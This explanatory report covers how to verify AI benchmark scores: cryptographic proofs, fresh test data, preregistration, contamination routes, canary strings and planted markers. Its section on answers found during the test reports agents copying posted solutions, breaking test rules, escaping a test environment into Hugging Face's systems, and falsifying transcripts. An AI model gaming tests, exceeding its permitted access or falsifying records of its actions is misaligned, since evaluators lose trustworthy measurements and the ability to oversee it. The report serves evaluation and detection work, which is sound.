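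The method took about 46 minutes to generate one proof for a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, and needed a 219-gigabyte file. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token, or fragment of text, it produces. Proofs for 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would have taken 16 days to generate one at a time, though the developer could have run them in parallel. South and colleagues also warned that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

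Proofs have become much faster since. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports proof times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. At 131 seconds each, 500 proofs would take about 18 hours. These times come from benchmarks that cover only the main operations in the calculation. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so the evaluator should find out whether rounding changes the score. The largest models in use have far more than 13 billion parameters.

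Liang and colleagues' system also fixes the order of steps. The evaluator chooses the measure, then the developer commits to the weights, and the evaluator reveals the test texts only after that commitment.

Another approach takes less computation but gives less certainty. A neural network works in layers, and each number in a layer is a simple function of a weighted sum of numbers in the layer before. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the developer put all these intermediate numbers in a Merkle tree. The checker picks one of the final numbers at random, asks for the numbers that feed into it, and recomputes it from those numbers and the committed weights. The checker then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check, working back layer by layer to the original question.

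This cuts the developer's work from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on image classifiers and a language model with 7 billion parameters, the check always detected when a model that behaved very differently had been substituted. It is not designed to detect a slightly altered model, and it reveals some of the model's internal numbers. It would suit an evaluator who worries that the developer answered the test with a larger model than the one it sells, and who can repeat the check over many items.

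Trusted hardware is another option. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and they can sign a statement of which program ran there. The developer could load the model's weights into this area, and the evaluator could load the test items. The processor would then run the agreed scoring program and sign the score together with hashes of the program, the weights and the items. Peng and colleagues rate the extra computation as low for trusted hardware and moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs. But trusted hardware requires the evaluator to trust the manufacturer and whoever runs the platform, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions.

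### Test data that the developer has not seen

All these methods can establish only that a particular model got a particular score on particular items. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can earn a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy on an audit set its developer already knew, yet score under 30% on fresh cases from the same population. It also shows that six of nine published certification schemes are at least partly exposed to this problem, though the cryptography works as intended in all of them. Three of the six are vulnerable only if the evaluator follows their designers' suggestion to use public test data.

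They propose using test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The developer first commits to the model. The evaluator then draws new cases at random from the target population and sends them to the developer, who proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on them.

With independent data, the evaluator can calculate how large a sample they need. Suppose they want an error rate of no more than t. They choose a cushion δ and pass the model if its error rate on n fresh items is at most t + δ. A model whose true error rate is t or less might still fail through bad luck, and a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ might pass through good luck. The chance of either mistake is at most

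2 × e^(−2nδ²)

If the limit is 10% and the cushion is two points, the model passes with an error rate of up to 12% on the sample. With 10,000 items, the formula gives 2 × e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. An evaluator who sees a pass can therefore be confident that the true error rate is at most 14%. Halving the cushion to one point requires four times as many items.

The formula is cautious because it covers every possible error rate. For rates between 10% and 14%, the usual normal approximation suggests that about 3,000 items would keep both chances below 0.001. If each item needs a proof that takes 131 seconds, producing the proofs one after another would take 15 days for 10,000 items and four and a half days for 3,000.

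The calculation treats each item as a new chance for the model to make a mistake at its true error rate. If the developer knew the items while building the model, the model's errors on them may not resemble its errors on other items.

Committing to the model first is therefore not enough if the evaluator then draws loans from the bank's old file, which may have been used to train the model. The evaluator could instead use applications that arrive after the commitment, since nobody can train a model on applications that do not exist yet. Approval rates for men and women would be available within weeks. Testing how well the model predicts default would take longer, because the evaluator would have to wait for borrowers to repay or default. The bank would still hold the new records, so the evaluator would also need the Merkle tree and the checks for missing items. Customers who apply again with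 the same details may resemble records in the training data, so the evaluator should report results for these customers separately.

Fresh data also stops being fresh once the evaluator sends it, because the developer could train the next version of the model on it. Luck and colleagues conclude that audits are unlikely to be secure if they use public test sets, or reuse a set after the developer has learned much of it. An evaluator who tests every new version therefore needs a continuing supply of new cases.

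The remedy works for accuracy and for differences in treatment between groups, which an evaluator can measure on new cases. It is hard to apply to claims about training, such as a promise that the model protects the privacy of people in its training data, because the developer has to choose that data.

### Registering the plan in advance

A dated document can prevent many of the same problems without any proofs. Before running the model, the developer gives the evaluator a plan that names the model, the test sets, the rules for excluding items, the prompts and settings, the number of attempts at each item, the scoring method and the pass mark. The developer also promises to report every result. If the plan contains trade secrets, the developer can submit a salted hash of it first, then reveal the plan and the salt with the results. Chou and colleagues wanted developers to register their search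 among models in the same way.

Promising to report every result is as important as the date of the commitment. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom note that AI companies announce the mathematical problems their systems solve but not the ones they tried and failed to solve, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They fixed a list of 68 open problems posed or collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős, gave five AI systems the same budget of $300 per problem, and reported all the results. One system scored 3% and the others scored zero. They note that this design prevents selective reporting but not contamination, because the published literature a model trained on may already contain part of a solution.

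*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that the judges who grade the answers also commit to their verdicts before learning which system wrote each answer. A blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter, would hold the commitments so that a judge could not later revise a verdict to suit a favourite company.

Registering a plan does not show that the developer wrote it before running the test. A developer who has seen the scores can write a plan that fits them and register it the next day. Registration is much stronger evidence if, at the time, the test items did not yet exist or the evaluator was holding them.

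### Encrypted answers and the First Proof project

An evaluator who writes the test can also commit to its answers. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own unpublished mathematical research and invited people to try them on AI systems. They encrypted their solutions on 5 February 2026 and released them, unchanged, on 13 February. During those eight days, participants could not copy the answers, and the organisers could not adapt them to the AI systems' output.

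Encryption is designed to hide data, and it does not always commit a person to one version of it, because some methods let them prepare a file that decrypts to different contents under different keys. An organiser who encrypts answers should therefore also publish a salted hash of them. Participants can likewise post a hash of their attempts before the answers come out.

The first round was a mostly sound example of commitment, but it also shows the limits of the method, because the encryption could not have revealed two problems. The organisers believed that none of the answers had appeared online, but they later reported that a short sketch of one proof had been on its author's homepage for some time. For another question, an AI system gave a better solution than the organisers' own, and the main idea of that solution turned out to be in an existing paper.

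The organisers also did not choose the questions independently of the models. They tested AI systems on about 20 questions, partly to find the limits of what the systems could do, and then settled on ten. Their four published criteria did not include whether the systems had failed, but the organisers had seen the systems' attempts before they chose. The success rate on those ten questions is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on research questions in general, and the organisers said that the set was not yet a benchmark.

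The encryption also did not control how participants produced their proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand some proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems used human judgment to select the best of a few attempts. OpenAI thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, and acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Readers could not tell from the result how much the model would have solved alone.

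*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round in which the organisers ran the tests themselves. They gave each of four systems one attempt at ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no further interaction. At least two expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. The mathematicians who contributed the problems had registered a description of each problem's solution in advance, covering its novelty and strategy, and how hard they thought the problem was. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten.

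Selection still affected the result. In preliminary tests, several AI models solved none of the ten problems that went into the benchmark, and the organisers dropped two other problems after seeing what the models found. This makes the benchmark harder for those models in particular, so comparing them on it with models that did not take part in the preliminary tests would be unfair.

The third round followed the same pattern in October 2026, with five systems and no human input. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, according to First Proof (2026). The project's *Third Batch* (2026) page links to the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the systems' logs and their code, so outsiders can check the grading as well as the answers.

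In all three rounds, the organisers wrote the test and the developers did not know the answers. Encryption would achieve less for a bank that tests its own model on its own loans. It would stop the bank from changing the recorded outcomes later, but the bank would have known them while building the model.

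## How leaked test items raise scores

A bank leaks test answers most directly when it trains its model on the loans in its own test. Answers can also reach a model that was not trained on the test. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five routes by what information reached the model and whether it arrived during training or during the test.

| What reaches the model | Example | What closes the route |
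|---|---|---|
| The test item | A website posts an exam with its answers, and the page ends up in the training data | Keeping the items out of training data |
| The item's source document | A question draws on a published medical case report that the model has read | Tracking sources, and writing questions that no single source answers |
| The later outcome | A model has to predict which firms that borrowed in 2022 would fail, but its training data includes news from 2024 | Asking only about events still undecided when the training data ends |
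| The general pattern | A new word problem follows a template the model has practised thousands of times | Changing names, numbers and details, or generating new items by a published method |
| An answer found during the test | A programming model looks up how someone else fixed the same bug | Cutting internet access, removing leaked files and reading the records of the run |

The table's order matters because each remedy leaves the next route open. A developer who keeps an exam out of the training data may still include the case reports behind it. Tracking those sources does not catch leaked outcomes, since a document from 2022 cannot contain what happened later. A question about an event after the end of training can still follow a template the model saw in training. Precautions during training also cannot stop a model from looking up the answer during the test.

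### What a private test protects

Angulo and colleagues conclude that a private test set protects only against leaks of the items themselves. This is broadly right, though privacy also makes answers harder to look up as long as nobody posts them online. When the developer supplies the test, however, the items are hidden from the public but not from the people who train the model.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out two drawbacks of private tests. Outsiders cannot easily verify the results, and sending questions to a developer's model may expose them. The paper suggests publishing each question only as the numbers a language model computes while reading it. A model could use those numbers to produce an answer, but ordinary training requires the words. The paper does not test this idea on a benchmark, and it acknowledges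 that attackers can recover the words from the numbers for some model designs. Even if the method works, it will protect only the test items.

Angulo and colleagues count a reworded question as a leaked item if keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. This includes exam questions that someone has translated or rewritten on a blog. Filters that search training data for matching strings of words often miss such copies. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4.

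Keeping a test question private may not prevent contamination if the question is built from a published case report. Suppose an evaluator reads a report on a patient with a rare disease and writes a private question asking which gene was responsible. Because the report was already public, the model may remember the gene instead of working it out from the symptoms. This is fine if the test measures knowledge of the medical literature, but it is contamination if the score is supposed to show how well the model would diagnose a new patient.

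### Practising for the test

Heavy practice on the same kind of task as the test is the hardest case to judge. Developers do this on a large scale, often without meaning to. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items equivalent to test items, meaning that a model that learned to solve one could solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The search covered only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training, so the true figure for CodeForces may be higher. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

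They then measured how such practice affects scores. The researchers trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as short stories. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on that half and on the half it had not practised. On a different set of detective puzzles, it stayed at around 28%. They call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends to new items from the same test but not to related tests. The detective puzzles are weak evidence that related tests are unaffected, since guessing would score about 24% and the model may have found them too hard.

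A smaller amount of puzzle training also raised scores. The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten puzzles, four for each practised puzzle. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on unpractised puzzles than the same models trained without the replacements. The researchers estimated that equivalents of a given MBPP item make up four in 10,000 real training examples, but they applied this rate to all 125 practised puzzles at once, so puzzles made up 5% of the training set.

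One can argue that all this is legitimate learning, like law students practising on past papers. A model that solves Python exercises because it was trained on thousands like them will also solve them for its users. Some evidence supports this view. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, from 55% to 67%. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a broader version of the argument, which is that a developer may aim to cover every common task in training, and the resulting model could be useful even if it copes badly with unfamiliar ones.

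They reply that developers should then say so, and that skill at tasks close to the training data may not carry over to others. Truong, Wang and colleagues explain in *Strategic Evaluation* how practising for a test can make its scores misleading even when no item has leaked. A test covers only some of the tasks that matter, and a developer who knows which ones has a reason to neglect the rest.

Suppose users bring a model ten kinds of task equally often, and a test covers four of them. The model gets 70% on those four and 50% on the other six, so users see an average of 58%. After heavy practice, it scores 90% on the test. If its accuracy on the other six is unchanged, the users' average rises to 66%, a gain of eight points compared with 20 on the test. If the practice displaced other training and accuracy on the other six fell to 35%, the users' average would drop slightly, to 57%, and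 the test score would still be 90%.

Both views can therefore be right about the score. A 90% is good evidence that the model can do those four kinds of task, but poor evidence of its general ability. An evaluator can find out which claim the score supports by testing the model on a related benchmark, chosen so that the model scores well above chance. Before any scoring, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of changes that should not affect a capable model, such as new names and numbers, and then reporting the scores on the original and altered items together.

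Truong and colleagues propose changing the developer's incentives instead. They prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed selection of tasks, a developer may always do better by specialising in them at society's expense. But if the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private collection, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might come up. This depends on what the developer expects, since one who guesses that the collection is narrow will still train narrowly.

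Each round of testing also shows the developer some of the tasks in the collection. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the harm from specialisation. The limit is proportional to m / (m + N), where N is the number of possible tasks and m is the number the developer has observed in past rounds. With 400 possible tasks, the limit reaches a fifth of its maximum after 100 observations and half after 400. Using fewer tasks per round slows this growth but makes each score noisier. The evaluator can compensate by adding tasks where user complaints or audits reveal a gap. These results come from mathematics and simulation, not observation of real developers, and they do not apply when the developer supplies the test.

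### Leaking a test on purpose

Researchers measure how much a leak adds to a score by training otherwise similar models with and without the test items. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. They trained each model from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

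With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped. For the largest model, 100 copies made up a large share of the training data, about 140 million of roughly 7 billion tokens, or 2%. The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them, however many copies they had been trained on. Even a single copy made the solutions measurably easier for a model to predict, but it did not noticeably raise the model's score.

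Larger models gain more from fewer copies of a leaked test. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, and added 1, 10 or 100 copies of a translation test to the training data. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The leak raised scores by up to about 9 points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger one. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much.

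Most of the models' improvement on the leaked translation test did not carry over to the following year's test, which had not leaked. Kocyigit and colleagues compared the two because training on the leaked test might also have made the models better translators. Average gains were up to 26 points larger on the leaked test.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, removed ability from the comparison. In each of 2,048 tasks, the model chooses one of four values to complete a database query or a short Python program. An arbitrary fact that appears nowhere in the task determines which value is correct, so a model without that fact can only guess. For each kind of task, Singh trained two versions of the same model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. Singh could then score every task on one version that had seen its fact and one that had not. The training data stated each fact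 in two formats and repeated each statement 32 times.

The versions without the fact scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The table shows how many percentage points the leaked fact added on the original tasks, reworded tasks, and tasks with a different structure but based on the same fact.

| Model and task | Original | Reworded | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
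| Mistral 7B, Python | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

Rewording the questions removed the whole gain in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment but almost none of it in Singh's. This is probably because Schaeffer's small models had memorized long solutions, which the reworded questions no longer triggered. Singh's models had learned a link between a label and a value, which still applied after the rewording. A score that stays high after rewording therefore doesn't prove that no test items leaked.

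The sizes of the effects in the table depend partly on the experiment's settings, including how strongly Singh applied the extra training to each model. The results show that a leak can raise a score, but they are a poor guide to how much it would raise a commercial system's score.

### Why some leaks add more than others

The gain in score depends first on what leaked. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted only the original sentences, or only their translations, into the training data, scores changed little and inconsistently. Inserting both as separate texts had more effect than inserting the translations alone, and inserting them as matched pairs, in the format of the test, had the largest effect.

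A model also needs some existing ability for a leak to raise its scores much. In Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, which the researchers had left out of the training data, the larger model scored below 2 BLEU even after seeing 100 copies of the test. But among the languages the model did know, the leak raised scores more for translation out of English, where the model was weaker, than for translation into English.

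A model can reproduce a short memorised answer, such as the letter for a multiple-choice question, more reliably than a long one, because one wrong token can lead to errors in the rest of the answer. If it reproduces each token of a memorised solution with 99% probability, it completes a 100-token solution correctly about 37% of the time and a 400-token one less than 2% of the time.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token, also affects how much leaked items raise scores. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which helps it recite memorized answers. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the scores of the most contaminated models tested by Schaeffer and colleagues by a factor of up to 40. It also roughly halved the scores of models with little or no contamination, so a lower score at a higher temperature does not by itself show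 that test items leaked.

Later training can weaken a leak's effect, because the model forgets what it no longer sees. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted 100 copies of the German–English test early in training, the larger model's score on it jumped to about 70 BLEU, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. A later leak caused a smaller jump but left a higher final score, because less training followed it. Copies scattered throughout training left the highest final scores. Scraped copies of a public test would probably be scattered like this, because developers usually shuffle their data.

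Schaeffer and colleagues saw similar fading when they trained models on up to 16 times as much new text. Uncontaminated models became better at predicting the MATH solutions, while heavily contaminated ones became worse. Training on MATH's official practice problems helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but it made models that had seen more than ten worse at predicting the solutions, apparently because they forgot the solutions faster than they learned the mathematics. A model that gets worse at a test after practising for it may therefore have memorised the test earlier, although ordinary forgetting can also lower a score.

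The effect of a leak varies too much for an evaluator to correct a score by subtracting a standard number of points. To judge whether a leak is likely to matter, the evaluator can ask the developer how many copies of the leaked items were in the training data, whether they included the answers, and how much training came afterwards. The evaluator can also test the model on items that did not leak.

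### Answers found during the test

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can also come across a test's answers through these tools. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, searched the records of its past tests for such cases and published its findings in late 2025.

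Cybench is a set of hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string. The challenges come from past competitions, and contestants had posted their solutions online. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 sometimes found these write-ups and copied the string. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair old bugs in real software, o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the software and read how its programmers had fixed the bug. Agents also found one Cybench answer without using the internet, because CAISI had accidentally left it in a configuration file.

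These answers did not have to be in the training data, so the problem can affect a benchmark newer than the model. CAISI treats tricking the automatic grader as a separate fault. For example, an agent that crashes a server by brute force, when the task was to exploit a particular weakness, has learned nothing about the answer. The remedy in that case is a better grader.

In CAISI's records, models rarely found existing answers to the tasks. Hamin and Edelman report that this happened in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, too few to change a total score much. The effect can be larger elsewhere. According to CAISI's *Background* page, Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. The models in CAISI's records are also old now. More recently, British government testers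 found that all five models they examined tried some kind of forbidden shortcut in hacking tasks, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

An agent may find an answer in one run and not in another, so benchmark designers cannot rule this out in advance. If the developer ran the test, the evaluator needs the transcripts, which record each step the agent took. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises using AI models to search them, because people cannot read thousands of long transcripts and spot checks will miss rare events. CAISI had several models score each transcript and averaged their confidence, and people then checked the cases the models flagged. The reviewing models did better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating.

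CAISI also recommends removing leaked files, stating the rules in the instructions, and failing any run that breaks those rules. It now runs its programming tests without internet access. For hacking tests, it allows a short list of sites, because agents also have legitimate uses for the internet, such as installing software. If a product will have internet access in real use, testing it offline may underestimate what it can do.

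Transcripts are good evidence only if the agent could not alter them. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, independent investigators estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts they studied contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications they found were small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out others that left no trace. An evaluator testing a very capable agent therefore also needs records from outside the test environment, such as a log of the agent's network traffic.

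### What published reports disclose

Angulo and colleagues propose that whoever publishes a score should state whether each of the five routes was controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. An evaluator could ask a developer the same five questions. "Unknown" is often an accurate answer about training data, especially from someone who did not build the model. It is harder to justify as a reason for not trying altered items or reading the transcripts, since anyone who runs the test can do both.

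A survey of how much developers and researchers already disclose covered 41 documents: 12 reports by developers on their own models, 20 papers introducing benchmarks and nine reports by outside evaluators. Three were excluded, and each of the other 38 was judged on the first capability score in its text. None addressed all five routes. Two fully described a control against leaked items, and none fully described one for source documents. In 21 documents the model could have looked something up during the test, and one of these described a control against it. The developers' own reports did not fully describe a control for any route, though some may have done so for a later score.

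Two people from outside the research team classified the documents independently, and often disagreed. The researchers measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The survey had eight questions, including some on other matters such as how the test was run. Across all eight, observed agreement averaged 0.76 and chance agreement 0.69, which gives a kappa of about 0.2. Kappa for individual questions ranged from 0 to 0.35. One of the two raters later reclassified some documents, and the kappa between that rater's first and second attempts was 0.84.

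Some kappa values were low because nearly every answer was "absent", which makes chance agreement very high. For source documents, the two people classifying the documents gave the same answer 79% of the time, but kappa was 0. For answers found during the test, they disagreed in substance, often about whether the question applied to a document, so the figure of one in 21 is unreliable. The finding that no document addressed all five routes is much firmer because it does not depend on how the researchers settled the disagreements. Neither person found a full description of a control for source documents in any of the 35 documents that both classified.

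## Canary strings and other markers placed in test data

To keep a test out of a model's training data, a developer has to recognise it among billions of web pages. Test authors can help by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file. The best-known one belongs to BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The string is a short warning that benchmark data should never appear in training data, followed by a random identifier of 32 digits and letters.

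A developer can search for the identifier and leave out every document that contains it, without needing a copy of the test. An outsider can also ask a finished model for the identifier. There are more than 10³⁶ possible identifiers of this kind, so a model that gives the right one has not produced it by chance.

The string now appears in many places besides BIG-bench's own files. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, BIG-bench's creators also wanted it included in discussions of the benchmark. Many later benchmarks include it in their own longer strings, so that a developer who filters for the BIG-bench string will also exclude benchmarks they have never heard of. Writers have also added it to blog posts about AI evaluation.

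### When a model recites the string

The same post lists five models that have reproduced the string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The last two came out in November 2025, more than three years after the string did.

Testers usually just ask the model for the canary string. With Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one tester needed three prompts, asking what a canary string is, whether the model knew of BIG-bench's, and whether it would try to reproduce that string. The tester had started on a chat site where the model found the answer by searching the web, and had to switch to another site. The test is only informative when the model can't search the web.

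A model that correctly reproduces a canary string when asked shows that its training data included some document containing the string. If the developer says it filters out such documents, the filter missed at least one. This does not show that the model trained on the test, because the document could have been a blog post that quotes the string and contains no test items. It also does not identify the test, since many benchmarks share the string.

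Suppose that 80% of models trained on the test files would reproduce the string, and so would 60% of models trained only on pages that quote it. If an evaluator initially considers these two kinds of training equally likely, seeing the model reproduce the string should raise their estimate that it was trained on the test files from 50% to 57% (0.8 / 1.4). These percentages are invented, but the more widely people quote a string, the closer the first two will be.

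The evidence against GPT-4 is stronger because it includes the contents of the test. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that the base version of the model, before its training as a chatbot, reproduced the canary string and large portions of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks that testers tried. OpenAI itself had found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data. If a model reproduces a canary string, an evaluator should therefore also prompt it for the test items. If the developer allows a search of the training data, finding the documents that contain the string would settle whether the test items are there too.

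### Filtering by string or by content

Dave Orr, who works on AI at Google DeepMind, has confirmed that Google filters out documents by looking for the text of benchmarks rather than for canary strings. It is therefore unsurprising that Gemini 3 Pro recited a canary string, and this is little evidence of whether the model saw any test questions.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's method is weaker than filtering for canary strings, because it would miss benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude, records of models working through test problems, and forum discussions of the answers. A commenter under the post, evidently Orr, replies that Google's method is stronger, because it removes any text that includes a benchmark question, whether or not the canary string is there. The commenter also says that the filter is surely imperfect and that using both methods would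 be preferable.

A developer can filter its training data for a canary string or for the content of a test. A string filter can catch marked copies of a test the developer has never seen, so an evaluator can ask the developer to filter for a private test's string without handing over the questions. The string filter misses unmarked copies, but a content filter can catch those if the developer knows about the test.

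Anthropic says in its report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it filtered training data using both text matching and canary strings. It removed documents that contained exact copies of at least five question-and-answer pairs from a test. For longer tests, it removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with the test. It also removed documents containing either the BIG-bench canary string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group.

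Claude Opus 4.5 can nevertheless reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. Anthropic's report does not explain why, but it says that some test documents got past the filters because of differences in formatting. A page that printed the string in an unusual way might have got through for the same reason.

Anthropic also found that reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had stayed in the training data. In one transcript, the model's working led to the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model then gave the correct answer to the problem, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. It asked test authors and people who publish models' answers to include canary strings in what they publish.

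### When a model does not know the string

A model that trained on a test may still fail to produce the test's canary string. The developer's software may have removed the string while cleaning web pages, or the model may have seen it too rarely to memorise it. The tester may also have asked in the wrong way. GPT-4o mini described a benchmark that does not exist when a tester asked about "BIG-BENCH" in capitals, but usually recognised "BIG-bench".

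A model can also fail to recite a canary string because its developer filtered the training data. A developer who removes every document containing the string will still keep copies of the questions that never had it, such as the AIME solutions. The resulting model has learned some of the answers but cannot recite the string. An evaluator can therefore conclude less from a model's failure to recite a string as developers get better at filtering for it.

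### A marker that gives a p-value

Many models that have seen a canary string cannot recite it, and when a model does recite one, the result is hard to turn into a probability. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can use a more sensitive test that relies on a random draw.

Before releasing the test, its author generates 1,000 random strings in the same format, picks one at random to put in the files, and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the evaluator ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability the model assigns them, highest first. If the published string ranks first, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

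This works because a model that never saw the published string has no information about which string the lottery picked. It may assign some strings a higher probability, perhaps because they contain more common digits, but the lottery was equally likely to pick any of them. The published string is therefore equally likely to land in any place, and the p-value is its rank divided by 1,000, so thirtieth place would give 0.03.

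The evaluator can calculate this p-value without knowing anything about the model's training or getting the model to recite the string. But the null hypothesis is only that the string was absent from the training data, so a low p-value does not show whether the string came from the test files or from a web page that quotes it.

### Random choices in the wording

To find out whether the model saw the questions, the author can randomize the wording of the questions themselves. For example, the author could write two equivalent versions of each of 200 questions, toss a coin to decide which version of each to publish, and keep the other secret. The evaluator later checks which version of each question the model assigns a higher probability to.

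Suppose each of 200 test questions has two versions, and a coin flip decides which one is published. A model that has seen neither version will prefer the published one for about 100 questions, with a standard error of seven. This holds even if one version reads more naturally, because the coin was equally likely to publish either. If the model prefers the published version for 120 questions, the p-value is about 0.003.

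A small preference is easier to detect with more questions. If training on the test data makes the model prefer the published version of a question 60% of the time, a significance test at the 5% level will detect this in about 86% of cases with 200 questions, but in only about a third with 50.

A watermark spreads many more random choices through the text. A language model rewrites the questions, and at each word a secret random key splits the possible next words into two halves, one of which the model favours. A model trained on the rewritten questions picks up a slight preference for the same words. Suppose the evaluator examines 10,000 of a model's word choices, each in a different context. If the model has not been exposed to the watermark, about 5,000 should fall in the favoured half, with a standard error of 50. A count of 5,150 is three standard errors above that, which gives a p-value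 of about 0.001.

Both methods change the test's wording, so the author has to check that each question still has the same answer and is no easier than before.

### Planted answers

Evaluators often have no access to token probabilities, but *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a marker that needs only the model's answers. The name comes from the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to stain stolen money.

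A test writer chooses several phrases that do not affect the meaning of a multiple-choice question, such as an invitation to trust one's intuition, and adds each phrase to a different batch of questions. For each phrase, the writer picks one answer letter at random and marks it as correct for every question in that batch. A model that trains on the test may learn to give that letter whenever the phrase appears.

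In a first trial, Cheng and colleagues inserted a single phrase into a tenth of the questions from part of MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Before training on the test, the language model Llama 2 7B gave the planted answer to 9.2% of the marked questions. After one pass through the test, it did so for 97.5% of them. One pass through the original version of the test raised the model's accuracy from 16.1% to 47.5%.

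A single phrase is not enough for an accusation, because a model that always answers C when unsure has a one-in-ten chance of matching a planted letter chosen at random. Cheng and colleagues therefore use several phrases and draw the planted letter separately for each. The evaluator notes the model's most frequent answer for each phrase and counts how many match the planted letters.

If the model never saw the test, its most frequent answers cannot depend on the draws. Each draw then matches with probability 1/K, where K is the number of possible answers, and the draws are independent. With B phrases, the chance of at least t matches is

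Σ from i = t to B of (B choose i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i)

where "B choose i" is the number of ways to pick i phrases out of B. The table gives the results for eight phrases and ten options.

| Matches out of eight | Chance of at least this many for a model that never saw the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 6 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 1.4 million |
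| 8 | 1 in 100 million |

Cheng and colleagues tried this on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before and after one pass of training on the marked test. With eight phrases in MMLU-Pro, the models matched none or one before training and seven or eight after. On Big-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks with seven possible answers, every model matched all eight after training, which would happen by chance about one time in six million.

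They also adapted the method to open-ended questions by planting a random opening phrase in the answers instead of a letter. Four of the five trained models matched every phrase. The fifth, Llama 2, matched four of six phrases, with a false positive rate of 0.127%, and also matched four when they used eight. No untrained model matched more than one.

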